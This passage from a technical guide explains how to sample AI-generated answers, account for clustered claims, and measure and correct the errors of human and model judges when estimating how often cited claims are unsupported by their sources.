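| 1,080 / 96 / 24 (proportional) | ±1.6 | ±16 | 1,200 |
| 800 / 200 / 200 | ±1.7 | ±5.5 | 960 |
| 400 / 400 / 400 (equal) | ±2.4 | ±3.9 | 490 |

The middle row is usually the best bargain. It gives up little precision in the overall rate and makes the medical rate usable.

The weights have to match the unit of measurement. The example assumes that answers in all strata have the same number of claims. If medical answers had three times as many, they would contain about 5.8% of all claims, and the claim-level rate would be 9.0%.

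Pinterest's system sets each item's chance of selection separately. A model gives each item a risk score, and items with more views or higher scores are more likely to enter the daily sample. The estimate weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an answer with a 1 in 100 chance would stand for 100 answers. The risk score never serves as a label, so a poor risk model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines this approach with stratified sampling and shows that, under mild conditions, the average error is smaller than with either method alone.

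Weights can't correct for items that had no chance of selection, so Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to every score. *DeepFact* (2026) samples claims from long research reports by importance and risk, and its example quota for the least important claims is 0%. That is a sensible way to build a hard test set, but weighting the results can't produce a failure rate for whole reports.

### Why 13 claims are worth fewer than 13

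Claims from the same answer tend to fail together. If a search returns a page about the wrong museum, the answer may get the opening date, visitor figure and Sunday policy all wrong. Thirteen claims from one answer therefore provide less information about a system than one claim from each of 13 answers.

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures how strong this tendency is. At 0, knowing that one claim failed says nothing about the others in the same answer. At 1, either all of an answer's claims fail or none do. The effect on precision follows in three steps. Score each claim 1 if it is unsupported and 0 otherwise, let σ² be the variance of a single score, and suppose each answer has *m* claims:

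1. The variance of the total score for one answer is *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ². The second part is there because each claim is correlated with the *m* − 1 others.
2. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the answer's average score: (σ² ÷ *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].
3. Averaging over *k* separate answers divides this by *k*. With *n* = *km* claims in total, the variance is (σ² ÷ *n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

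If the claims were independent, the variance would be σ² ÷ *n*. The remaining factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The formula assumes answers of equal length. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where people in the same neighbourhood resembled each other, as claims in the same answer do here.

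To plan a sample, an evaluator starts with the number of independent claims needed. For an unsupported rate *p* and a margin *d* at 95% confidence:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

With a rate of 11% and a margin of 2 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 0.02², or about 940 claims. If each answer has 13 claims and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 12 × 0.2 = 3.4, so the evaluator needs about 3,200 claims, or roughly 245 answers. Someone who ignored clustering would label 940 claims from 72 answers and report a margin of 2 points when the true margin was about 3.7.

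### Estimating the correlation

Most published values of ρ are for outcomes other than citation support. Żatuchin's study measured whether a reply named a person, and treated the 20 replies to each prompt as a cluster. The correlation was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 replies had an effective sample size of about 407. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of whether Gemini models flatter their users, found a correlation of 0.171 across replies to the same prompt, which gave its 8,830 replies an effective sample size of 1,716.

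The AI Overviews audit allows a rough estimate of ρ for support itself. Overviews contained about 13 claims each, and 11% of the claims were unsupported. If claims had failed independently, about 78% of overviews would have contained at least one unsupported claim, but only 58% did. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered yes-or-no results, that difference corresponds to a ρ of about 0.13. The estimate treats all overviews as equally long, and variation in length would explain some of the difference, so the true ρ could be lower. With ρ at 0.13, the example above would need about 185 answers instead of 245. A planning value of 0.2 is therefore somewhat cautious, which seems right until an evaluator has data from the system being tested.

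After labelling, the evaluator no longer needs to assume a value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which come directly from the labels. For each answer, subtract the expected number of failures from the actual number. An answer with ten claims and three failures, in a sample with an 11% failure rate, gives 3 − 1.1 = 1.9. Then:

standard error = √(sum of the squared differences over all answers) ÷ total number of claims

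The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Correlation varies too much between tasks for an evaluator to confidently reuse a value from another task. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements these calculations.

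The direct calculation also works when answers differ in length. The simple formula can be inaccurate when length is related to failure. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found this in one dataset, where the formula predicted that clustering would multiply the spread of the estimates by 5.55, but resampling the data gave 4.46. If the sample contains several answers about the same event, or several runs of one query, the whole group should count as one cluster.

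Sampling error is a minor problem in the largest audits. With 98,020 claims and a ρ of 0.2, the AI Overviews audit's margin of error would be about 0.4 points. Its choice of queries and the pages it did not read could easily matter more.

### More answers, or more claims from each

Each extra claim from the same answer adds less information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that items from one cluster, however many there are, never give more information than 1 ÷ ρ independent items. If ρ is 0.2, the claims in one answer give no more information than five independent claims. The table shows the sample size needed for a margin of 2 points when 11% of claims are unsupported.

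| Claims labelled per answer | Design effect | Total claims | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1,500 | 376 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 3,200 | 245 |
| No limit | – | – | 188 |

The best choice depends on costs. If preparing an answer costs *A* and labelling one claim costs *C*, the cheapest number of claims per answer is:

*m* = √[(*A* ÷ *C*) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) gives a realistic labelling time. Its three annotators each took about three minutes per claim while consulting up to ten web pages. If one annotator needs three minutes per claim, and collecting an answer, saving its pages and reading it takes 12 minutes, the formula gives four claims to label per answer when ρ is 0.2. The work would then take about 150 hours, compared with about 210 hours for labelling all 13 claims per answer and about 235 for labelling one.

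When people do the labelling, it is usually better to label a few claims from each of many answers than every claim from fewer answers. The evaluator should pick the claims at random and give those from long answers more weight, since four claims out of 20 represent more text than four out of five. When a language model does the labelling, each additional claim takes little extra work, so the evaluator may as well label them all. The evaluator also needs to label every claim to measure *response-level exposure*, the share of answers with at least one failed citation, because four sampled claims could all be sound while a fifth is not.

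### Failures too rare to appear

Some failures are serious but uncommon, such as a citation for a dangerous drug dose that the source doesn't give. A sample may contain none, which doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent claims is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the *rule of three*:

upper limit of the 95% confidence interval ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

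If 300 claims contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The exact calculation for 1% gives 299 claims, the figure Kaur gives for harmful outputs. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims.

Clustering also weakens this evidence. If 299 clean claims came from 23 answers with a design effect of 3.4, they would be equivalent to about 88 independent claims, and the upper limit would be about 3.4%. An evaluator looking for rare failures should therefore take a few claims from each of many answers. The evaluator should also concentrate on the kinds of question where the failure would do harm, although the upper limit then applies only to those questions.

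### Running the same query again

An evaluator learns less from running the same query again than from running a new one. The variance of an average score comes partly from the choice of queries and partly from random variation between runs, and repeating queries reduces only the second part. In an example of Miller's, where queries range evenly from very easy to very hard, running each query twice reduces the variance by a third. Using twice as many queries would halve it for about the same cost, and no number of repeat runs would reduce it by more than two thirds.

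Repeats are worthwhile when the evaluator can't get more queries, as with a small set written by experts. They also help investigate a particular failure. If an answer cites the wrong museum once in ten runs, the cause may be chance variation in the search results, but if it does so every time, the cause is probably something about the query or the sources. Miller advises against turning down a model's randomness to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

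### A fixed panel or a fresh draw

A monitoring programme can ask the same queries every week or draw new ones. A fixed panel is better at detecting change. If each weekly rate has a margin of error of 2 points, the difference between two fresh samples has a margin of about 2.8 points, because both samples contribute error. When the queries are the same, the hard ones are hard in both weeks, so part of the error cancels. If the results for each query have a correlation of 0.5 between weeks, the margin falls to 2 points.

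But a panel goes out of date. One written in January has no questions about events in June, and its question about this year's free Sundays will be obsolete by next January. Public test questions are also prone to *contamination*, because a provider may train on them and pages that discuss the correct answers may turn up in the search results. A panel can then show improvement that ordinary users don't experience. Keeping the panel private reduces this risk.

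A fresh sample reflects what people currently ask, so Pinterest draws one each day. But the rate can then change because the questions have changed. During a football tournament, for example, a service may receive more questions about fixtures and scores, and the sources for those answers change within hours.

An evaluator might label 250 fresh answers a week to estimate the current rate, and run a fixed panel of 100 queries to detect changes. If both rates rise, the system or the pages it finds have probably changed. If only the fresh rate rises, a new mix of questions is the more likely cause. The evaluator can replace a tenth of the panel each month, running the old and new queries side by side once so that the replacement isn't mistaken for a change in the system.

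### Several languages

A rate measured in English may not hold in other languages. Żatuchin asked for recommendations in five languages and compared nine English prompts with exact translations. The replies named a person 36.7% of the time in English and 15.6% in the local language. With only nine pairs, the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for clustering. Citation support, which the study didn't measure, could easily differ too if a search system finds different sources in each language.

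Translated queries are useful for comparing languages because the question stays the same, but they add less information than the same number of independent queries. MGSM, a mathematics test that Miller examined, asks the same 250 questions in ten languages. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so its 2,500 items gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. To estimate the failure rate in Polish, an evaluator should use questions that Polish speakers asked, because a translated list reflects the interests of people who wrote in English. Each major language should be its own stratum, and people who read that language should check a share of its labels.

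### Private questions

Logged queries can contain names, symptoms, debts and legal troubles. Amani and colleagues worked only with people who had given explicit consent. They keep the conversations on secured servers, won't publish them, and will delete them within three years. To avoid passing one company's data to another, they labelled each service's conversations with a model from the same company. They excluded prompts with personal information from the set of 1,000 that they sent to all four models.

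Removing prompts that contain personal details also removes many high-stakes questions, because people tend to give such details when they ask about their health, money or legal position. A provider can reduce this bias by replacing names and places with invented ones of the same kind and keeping the rest of the question. It should then run the edited query and judge the new answer, since the original may rely on the removed details. If the edited query could still identify someone, the provider can label the answer inside its own systems and release only totals.

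### Saving the evidence with the answer

Because pages change and repeat runs bring different sources, the evaluator should immediately save each answer with its cited pages. The saved text also has to be complete. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared two ways of answering questions from a small collection of research documents. In its first analysis, the judge received shortened passages for 128 of the 132 cited claims from one system and full text for the other. The judge labelled 34.1% of the first system's cited claims as unsupported, but only 12.1% when it received the full passages. The system that had seemed far worse then had the larger share of supported claims.

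Some pages are hard to save. Agnoli and colleagues tried up to six methods for each page, from a direct download to a copy in a web archive, and still could not read 11.7% of the pages the overviews cited. Trying several methods is sensible, but the record should show which one worked, because an archived copy may be older than the answer.

For each query in the sample, the evaluator should store:

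- the query, its language, the location and time of the run, and its chance of selection;
- the product and model version, and whether the system searched;
- the full answer, with the position of every citation;
- the address, download time and complete text of each cited page, or the error if the download failed;
- the passages that the model received, if the evaluator can get them.

It is easy to forget to record each query's chance of selection, and often impossible to reconstruct it later. Without it, the weights are guesses. Saved evidence also helps when a rate suddenly jumps. At Pinterest, staff respond to an alert by relabelling the same sampled items, and experts review the ones that influenced the estimate most. If the new labels differ even though the material hasn't changed, the jump may have come from the judge rather than the system.

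## How accurate the labels are, and how to correct for their errors

A failure rate is calculated from labels, and both people and judge models mislabel some claims. Collecting more claims doesn't correct for this. A judge that passes a third of unsupported claims will pass about a third of them whether the sample has 100 claims or 100,000, so the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The evaluator has to measure how often the judge errs and in which direction, then adjust the failure rate.

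### People and GPT-4o on the same citations

The fullest evidence on how people and a model label the same citations comes from the 2024 TREC track. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of trained NIST assessors, using answers from 45 systems to 36 questions from Bing's search logs. Each label covers one sentence and the first passage cited for it. The assessors labelled the answers to 22 questions from scratch, producing 6,742 labels. For the other 14 questions, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it, producing another 4,165.

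| Condition | Labelled by | Full support | Partial | None | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | People | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% | 56% |
| From scratch | GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | |
| Model's label shown | People | 43.5% | 25.8% | 30.7% | 72% |
| Model's label shown | GPT-4o | 49.1% | 31.9% | 19.0% | |

Two labellers will sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures agreement beyond that:

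κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. If the people and GPT-4o had assigned the three grades at random, in the proportions shown for the from-scratch condition, they would have agreed on about 34% of pairs. They actually agreed on 56%, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.57 for the condition in which people saw the model's label.

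The two sets of labels agreed much more closely on how the systems ranked than on individual sentences. Thakur and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, and every value was above 0.79. Ignoring ties, about nine in ten pairs of systems came out in the same order. Rankings can agree even when individual labels don't, because some errors average out over many sentences and a lenient judge raises every system's score. But monitoring requires accurate scores as well as accurate rankings, and the people found no support almost twice as often as GPT-4o did.

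Most of the gap between the two pass rates comes from the partial support grade. If only "no support" counts as a failure and the human labels are assumed correct, GPT-4o caught only about 40% of failures and passed 93% of everything else. It labelled most of the failures it missed as partial support. If only full support had counted as a pass, the two pass rates would have been much closer, at 40.8% and 46.1%. An evaluator therefore has to measure the judge's errors under the same rule for partial support as the published rate.

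### When the human label is wrong

The assessors were not always right. Thakur and colleagues sampled 15 disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors per question, 537 pairs in all, and had another person label them independently. In the from-scratch condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs and with the original assessor on 31%. In the other condition, they agreed with GPT-4o on 52% and with the assessor on 37%.

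These percentages cover only disagreements. If the independent judge was always right, and every label on which the assessors and GPT-4o agreed was correct, GPT-4o would have been right on about 78% of all from-scratch pairs and the assessors on about 70%. Those assumptions are generous, because only one person did the re-check and nobody looked for errors shared by the assessors and the model. The result is better evidence that the human labels were a flawed standard than that GPT-4o was a good judge.

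Some of the human errors came from careless reading. In one case, the sentence said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the assessor chose "no support" even though the passage gave both ages. Assessors also sometimes chose "full support" when the passage contained nothing relevant, perhaps because they already knew the fact. For example, someone who knows that the museum opened in 1987 could make this mistake with a page that gives no date.

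GPT-4o made different errors. It treated similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as equivalent. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and labelled the whole sentence fully supported. It also labelled a sentence partially supported when the passage shared its theme but supported none of its content.

On the disputed pairs, a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the assessors. Both models labelled about half of these pairs as partial support, while the original assessors labelled 47% as no support and the independent judge labelled 50% as full support. So both models tended to choose the middle grade in a way that neither set of human labels supports, and adding Llama as a second judge would not have revealed this.

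Showing assessors the model's label probably influenced them, though this may not explain the whole rise in agreement from 56% to 72%, because the two conditions used different questions. Pairs that GPT-4o called partially supported and assessors called unsupported fell from 15.1% to about 8.5% of the total. Pairs that GPT-4o called fully supported and assessors called unsupported barely changed, going from 5.9% to 6.3%. The assessors apparently kept overruling the model's large errors but deferred to it more often on close calls.

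The people who label a *calibration set* (the items used to estimate a judge's errors) should therefore not see the judge's labels. Otherwise the judge will seem more accurate than it is. Two people should label each item independently, with a third settling disagreements. It also helps if each annotator marks the words that support the claim, and if someone rereads the source before accepting "absent", since the assessors often missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage.

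A newer judge was also lenient. In the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues compared NIST assessors with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 17 longer questions. They report high rank correlations and consider the model a reliable substitute for people when ranking systems. However, the model gave a higher weighted recall than the assessors did to every system that both had scored. For one system the score was 0.68 instead of 0.41, and for another it was 0.82 instead of 0.78. Because the error differs between systems, subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct it, which is a particular problem when comparing providers.

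### A scorer that works on short claims can fail on long answers

Many evaluators use small trained models because they are much cheaper to run than a large language model. Most of these models return a score instead of a label. One measure of their quality is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

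*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers against human support labels. The table gives the AUROC for three of them. The entailment model, like ALCE's, predicts whether one text follows from another. BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning. MiniCheck is built to check claims against documents.

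| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA, and Ding and colleagues could not isolate the reason. Long answers alone can't explain the difference, because the same model was the best on HAGRID, where answers are also long but the evidence consists of short quotes. LFQA's evidence passages run to about 320 words, so their length may be the cause. However, doubling the amount of text the model could read did not help, and another entailment model, trained on different data, reached 0.72 on LFQA.

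Choosing a scorer by its results on other datasets worked badly. When the scorer with the best average on three of the first four datasets was applied to the remaining one, its AUROC was on average 0.172 below that of the best scorer for that dataset. An evaluator should instead label a few hundred claims from the monitored system and test the candidate scorers on those. Even a scorer with a high AUROC needs a cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported", and a cut-off that suits short claims may label too many long ones as supported. The evaluator should choose the cut-off on one part of the labelled sample and measure the errors on another.

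The scores of a large language model, Claude Opus 4.8, varied less but still ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 on the same four datasets. It cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 72 of 480 items. In a separate test on 160 items, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.83) but only moderately with people (κ of about 0.47). Given the TREC re-check, some of the disagreements with people may be human errors. But two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement can't replace human labels.

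### Correcting with the judge's two error rates

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can work back from the judged rate to the true one. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. It uses four quantities:

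- θ (theta), the true share of claims that are supported;
- *p*, the share that the judge labels as supported;
- *q*₁, the share of supported claims that the judge passes (its *sensitivity*);
- *q*₀, the share of unsupported claims that the judge fails (its *specificity*).

The derivation takes three steps:

1. The judge passes *q*₁ of the supported claims, which contributes θ*q*₁ to *p*. It also wrongly passes 1 − *q*₀ of the unsupported claims, which contributes (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).
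2. Adding these and collecting the terms in θ gives *p* = θ(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + 1 − *q*₀.
3. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge labels 89% of claims as supported, and correctly labels 97% of the claims that are supported. If it also correctly labels 80% of unsupported claims, the true share of supported claims is (0.89 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.69 ÷ 0.77, or 89.6%. If it correctly labels only 60% of unsupported claims, the true share is 0.49 ÷ 0.57, or 86.0%.

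The judge reports an unsupported rate of 11% in both cases, but the actual rate is 10.4% in the first and 14.0% in the second. In the first case, the judge wrongly fails about 2.7 of every 100 claims and wrongly passes about 2.1, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel. In the second, it wrongly fails 2.6 and wrongly passes 5.6. Overall accuracy would not show this difference clearly, because it is 95% in the first case and 92% in the second.

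The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels have no relation to the truth. The correction multiplies any error in *p* by 1 ÷ *J*, so with a *J* of 0.57, an error of one percentage point becomes about 1.8 points. GPT-4o's *J* in the 2024 TREC study was only about 0.33 when measured against the from-scratch assessors, with "no support" counted as the failure.

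### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't need the two error rates separately. The evaluator measures how far the judge's pass rate differs from the human one on a random calibration set, and subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the full sample:

corrected rate = judged rate on the full sample − (judged rate − human rate on the calibration set)

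Suppose the judge passes 270 of 300 calibration items (90%) and people pass 258 (86%). The judge's pass rate is then four points too high. If it passes 89% of the full sample, subtracting those four points gives a corrected rate of 85%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also examine a tuned version called PPI++:

corrected rate = human rate on the calibration set + λ × (judged rate on the full sample − judged rate on the calibration set)

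Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The tuned version uses the value that gives the smallest variance, so a worse judge has less influence.

To compare the methods, suppose the 300 calibration items break down as follows:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 252 | 6 |
| People fail | 18 | 24 |

So *q*₁ is 252 ÷ 258, or 0.977, and *q*₀ is 24 ÷ 42, or 0.571. The next table gives each estimate with its 95% margin, assuming that each calibration claim comes from a different answer and that the judge has labelled so many claims that only the calibration set adds uncertainty.

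| Method | Estimated supported rate | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 89.0% | Unknown bias |
| Human labels alone | 86.0% | ±3.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 84.2% | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered | 85.0% | ±3.2 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned (λ = 0.73) | 85.3% | ±3.0 |

The Rogan-Gladen margin is the widest because the formula divides by *J*, which is 0.55 here. With *n* judged claims in the full sample, and *m*₁ supported and *m*₀ unsupported claims in the calibration set, its variance is about:

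[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀) ÷ *m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ *J*²

For the ordinary prediction-powered estimate, let *D* be the share of the *m* calibration items on which the judge and people disagree, and *B* the judge's average error. The variance is:

*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (*D* − *B*²) ÷ *m*

In the example, *D* is 24 ÷ 300 = 0.08 and *B* is 0.04.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a random calibration set and large samples, the prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They tested the methods with 41 to 49 human calibration labels on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned estimate and 35 to 44 for the ordinary one. For Rogan-Gladen they were 76 to 96 points wide, so the evaluator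 learns almost nothing from them.

### When the calibration set has a different mix

Rogan-Gladen has an important advantage when the calibration set and the full sample contain different shares of unsupported claims. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both, but that error depends on the share of unsupported claims. Suppose the evaluator deliberately makes half of the calibration items unsupported to study failures more closely. With the error rates in the example, the judge would pass 70% of this set and people would pass 50%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 20-point difference from 89% and give 69%, which is far too low. Rogan-Gladen would still give about 84%, because it estimates error rates separately for supported and unsupported claims. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the calibration set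 and the test data had different shares of correct answers.

The advantage depends on *q*₀ and *q*₁ staying the same, but they may change if the types of failure change. A judge that easily spots claims with no evidence may miss claims that overstate a source, so a calibration set full of invented facts would make *q*₀ look too high. The rates may also differ between providers or drift over time.

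The tuned prediction-powered estimate is usually the best choice when the calibration set is drawn at random from the current sample. If the evaluator deliberately chose some kinds of item more often, weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection restores the right mix. Rogan-Gladen is more useful when such weighting is impossible, for example when the calibration set is older and had a different failure rate, provided there is good reason to think the judge's error rates have not changed.

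The reported margin should include uncertainty from both the calibration set and the judged set. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the bootstrap, which simulates repeated sampling. The evaluator randomly draws a new version of each set from the existing one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the corrected rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole answers instead of single claims accounts for the clustering of claims within answers.

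### The verifier check in the AI Overviews audit

Xu and colleagues checked their judge before reporting that 11.0% of claims in Google's AI Overviews were unsupported. Two annotators relabelled 100 of the claims, 20 for each of the five labels the judge had assigned, and agreed almost perfectly with each other (κ = 0.94). The final human labels matched the judge's on 98 of the 100. The two mistaken labels, one "clear" and one "vague", were both too generous.

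Weighted by how common each label was, the judge's accuracy across the audit was 95.6%, as Xu and colleagues also report. The 98% figure overstates it because 60 of the 100 checks went to the three failing labels, which together cover only 11% of claims. At 95.6% accuracy, about 4.4% of claims have a wrong label, which is large compared with the 11% rate being measured.

The annotators sampled claims by the judge's label, so the check estimates how often each label is wrong and does not directly estimate *q*₀ or *q*₁. A label's errors can change the unsupported rate by the label's error rate multiplied by its share of claims. For "clear", one error in 20 is 5%, and 5% of the 84.6% of claims with that label is 4.2 points. If the misjudged claim was unsupported, and one "clear" claim in 20 is like it, the unsupported rate rises from 11.0% to about 15.3%. If it should have been "vague", the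 rate doesn't change, because both labels count as supported. The misjudged "vague" claim was probably unsupported, since "vague" is the weakest passing label, but that error adds only 0.2 points.

Taking the errors at face value therefore gives an unsupported rate between about 11.2% and 15.5%. If the rate were 15.5%, the judge would have caught only 71% of unsupported claims, even though it never marked a supported claim as unsupported in the check.

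With only twenty items per label, the measured error rates could also be far from the true rates by chance. For each result, the table shows the 95% upper limit on the error rate, the same kind of limit as the rule of three.

| Judge's label | Share of claims | Errors found | Upper limit of error rate | Largest effect on the unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | 1 of 20 | 21.6% | +18.3 points |
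| Vague | 4.4% | 1 of 20 | 21.6% | +0.9 points |
| Ambiguous, incorrect or omitted | 11.0% | 0 of 20 for each | 13.9% | −1.5 points |

The check is good evidence that most of the reported failures deserved a failing label. Even if 13.9% of them were mistaken, the unsupported rate would fall only to about 9.5%. The check is weak evidence about missed failures. On these numbers alone, the true unsupported rate could be as high as 29%, although nothing suggests that it is. If annotators checked 300 "clear" claims and found no errors, the upper limit on that label's error rate would fall to 1%, which would add about 0.8 points to the unsupported rate.

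The annotators also worked from the same matched references as the judge, so if the judge missed a relevant passage elsewhere in the cited pages, they may have missed it too. A separate test in which people search the full pages would catch these errors.

### How many items to label, and which ones

For the ordinary prediction-powered estimate, the number of calibration items needed for a margin *d* at 95% confidence is:

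*m* = 1.96² × (*D* − *B*²) ÷ *d*²

This assumes a very large judged sample. The table compares two judges with using human labels alone, when people pass 86% of claims.

| Target margin | Human labels alone | Judge disagrees on 8% of items (average error 4 points) | Judge disagrees on 3% of items (average error 1 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 510 | 330 | 130 |
| ±2 points | 1,160 | 750 | 290 |
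| ±1 point | 4,630 | 3,010 | 1,150 |

About 300 items are a reasonable start for a single overall rate, with a margin of roughly three points for the weaker judge and two for the better one. To report a separate corrected rate for medical questions, the evaluator would need a similar number of medical claims. Corrected rates can be very imprecise. The 95% interval around Agnoli and colleagues' estimate for health overviews spanned 23 points.

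Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points. But the corrected rate in that example is zero, and the interval is narrower because their method cuts off the part below zero. The example is therefore a poor guide for a system with around 86% of its claims supported.

A judge's errors can cluster within answers just as citation failures do, so calibration claims should come from as many different answers as possible.

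The best split between supported and unsupported items depends on where the judge errs. For Rogan-Gladen, Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule:

*m*₀ ÷ *m*₁ ≈ (1 ÷ *p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀) ÷ (1 − *q*₁)]

With *p* at 0.89, *q*₀ at 0.80 and *q*₁ at 0.97, the ratio is about 0.32, so a set of 300 should contain about 73 unsupported claims, compared with about 31 in a random sample. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with around 10 items of each kind to get rough error rates for the formula.

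Nobody knows which claims are unsupported until people have labelled them, so it is easier to sample by the judge's label, as Xu and colleagues did, and weight the results by each label's share of claims. In the example with 300 items, the judge was wrong on 18 of the 270 claims it passed and 6 of the 30 it failed. To estimate the overall rate with the smallest margin of error, the evaluator should divide the human labels between these two groups in proportion to each group's share of claims times the standard deviation of its errors. That puts about 250 of the 300 human labels on claims the judge passed. An equal split is better for checking whether each of the judge's labels is reliable.

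### When a correction makes the estimate worse

Correcting a small bias can add more error than it removes. The judge with a *q*₁ of 0.97 and a *q*₀ of 0.80 had a raw rate of 89.0%, only 0.6 points below the truth. With 300 random calibration items, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it would usually be further from the truth than the raw rate. With a *q*₀ of 0.60, the raw rate is 3.0 points too high and the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the correction helps slightly. The evaluator can't know which case applies without human labels, and a raw rate that happens to be right this month may not be right after the failure rate changes. It is therefore sensible to publish the raw and corrected rates together, with the estimated *q*₀ and *q*₁ and the number of items used to estimate each.

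Using a weak judge can also make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when a Rogan-Gladen-corrected estimate is more precise than one from the same human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judged items. If the judge is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, and 89% of claims are supported, it has to be right at least 92% of the time. If half of the claims are supported, 85% is enough. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition. In the earlier examples, the judge with a *q*₀ of 0.80 meets the general version of this condition, but the one with a *q*₀ of 0.60 doesn't. The tuned prediction-powered estimate largely avoids the problem, because it gives a weak judge little weight.

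Rogan-Gladen is unusable when *J* is close to zero, because the formula divides by *J*. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge a small model's answers (Gemma 3 12B) to multiple-choice biology questions. The estimated *J* was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Because the interval includes zero, the judge may be no better than guessing. A corrected rate above 100% or below 0% is another warning sign. For example, the corrected rate exceeds 100% when the judge passes 89% of the full sample but passed only 87% of the supported claims in the calibration set, and capping the estimate at 100% hides the problem. This can happen by chance in a small calibration set, but the judge may also behave differently on the two sets of claims.

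Correcting the labels can also introduce human errors. Adjusting GPT-4o's labels to match the original TREC assessors would raise the share of sentences with no support from 18% to 35%. Yet when those assessors and GPT-4o disagreed, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o more often. Both methods treat the calibration labels as correct, and neither margin of error allows for mistakes in them. If money is short, 200 items labelled and reconciled by two people are probably a better basis for correction than 400 labelled in a hurry by one person.

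## What providers publish and what public benchmarks cover

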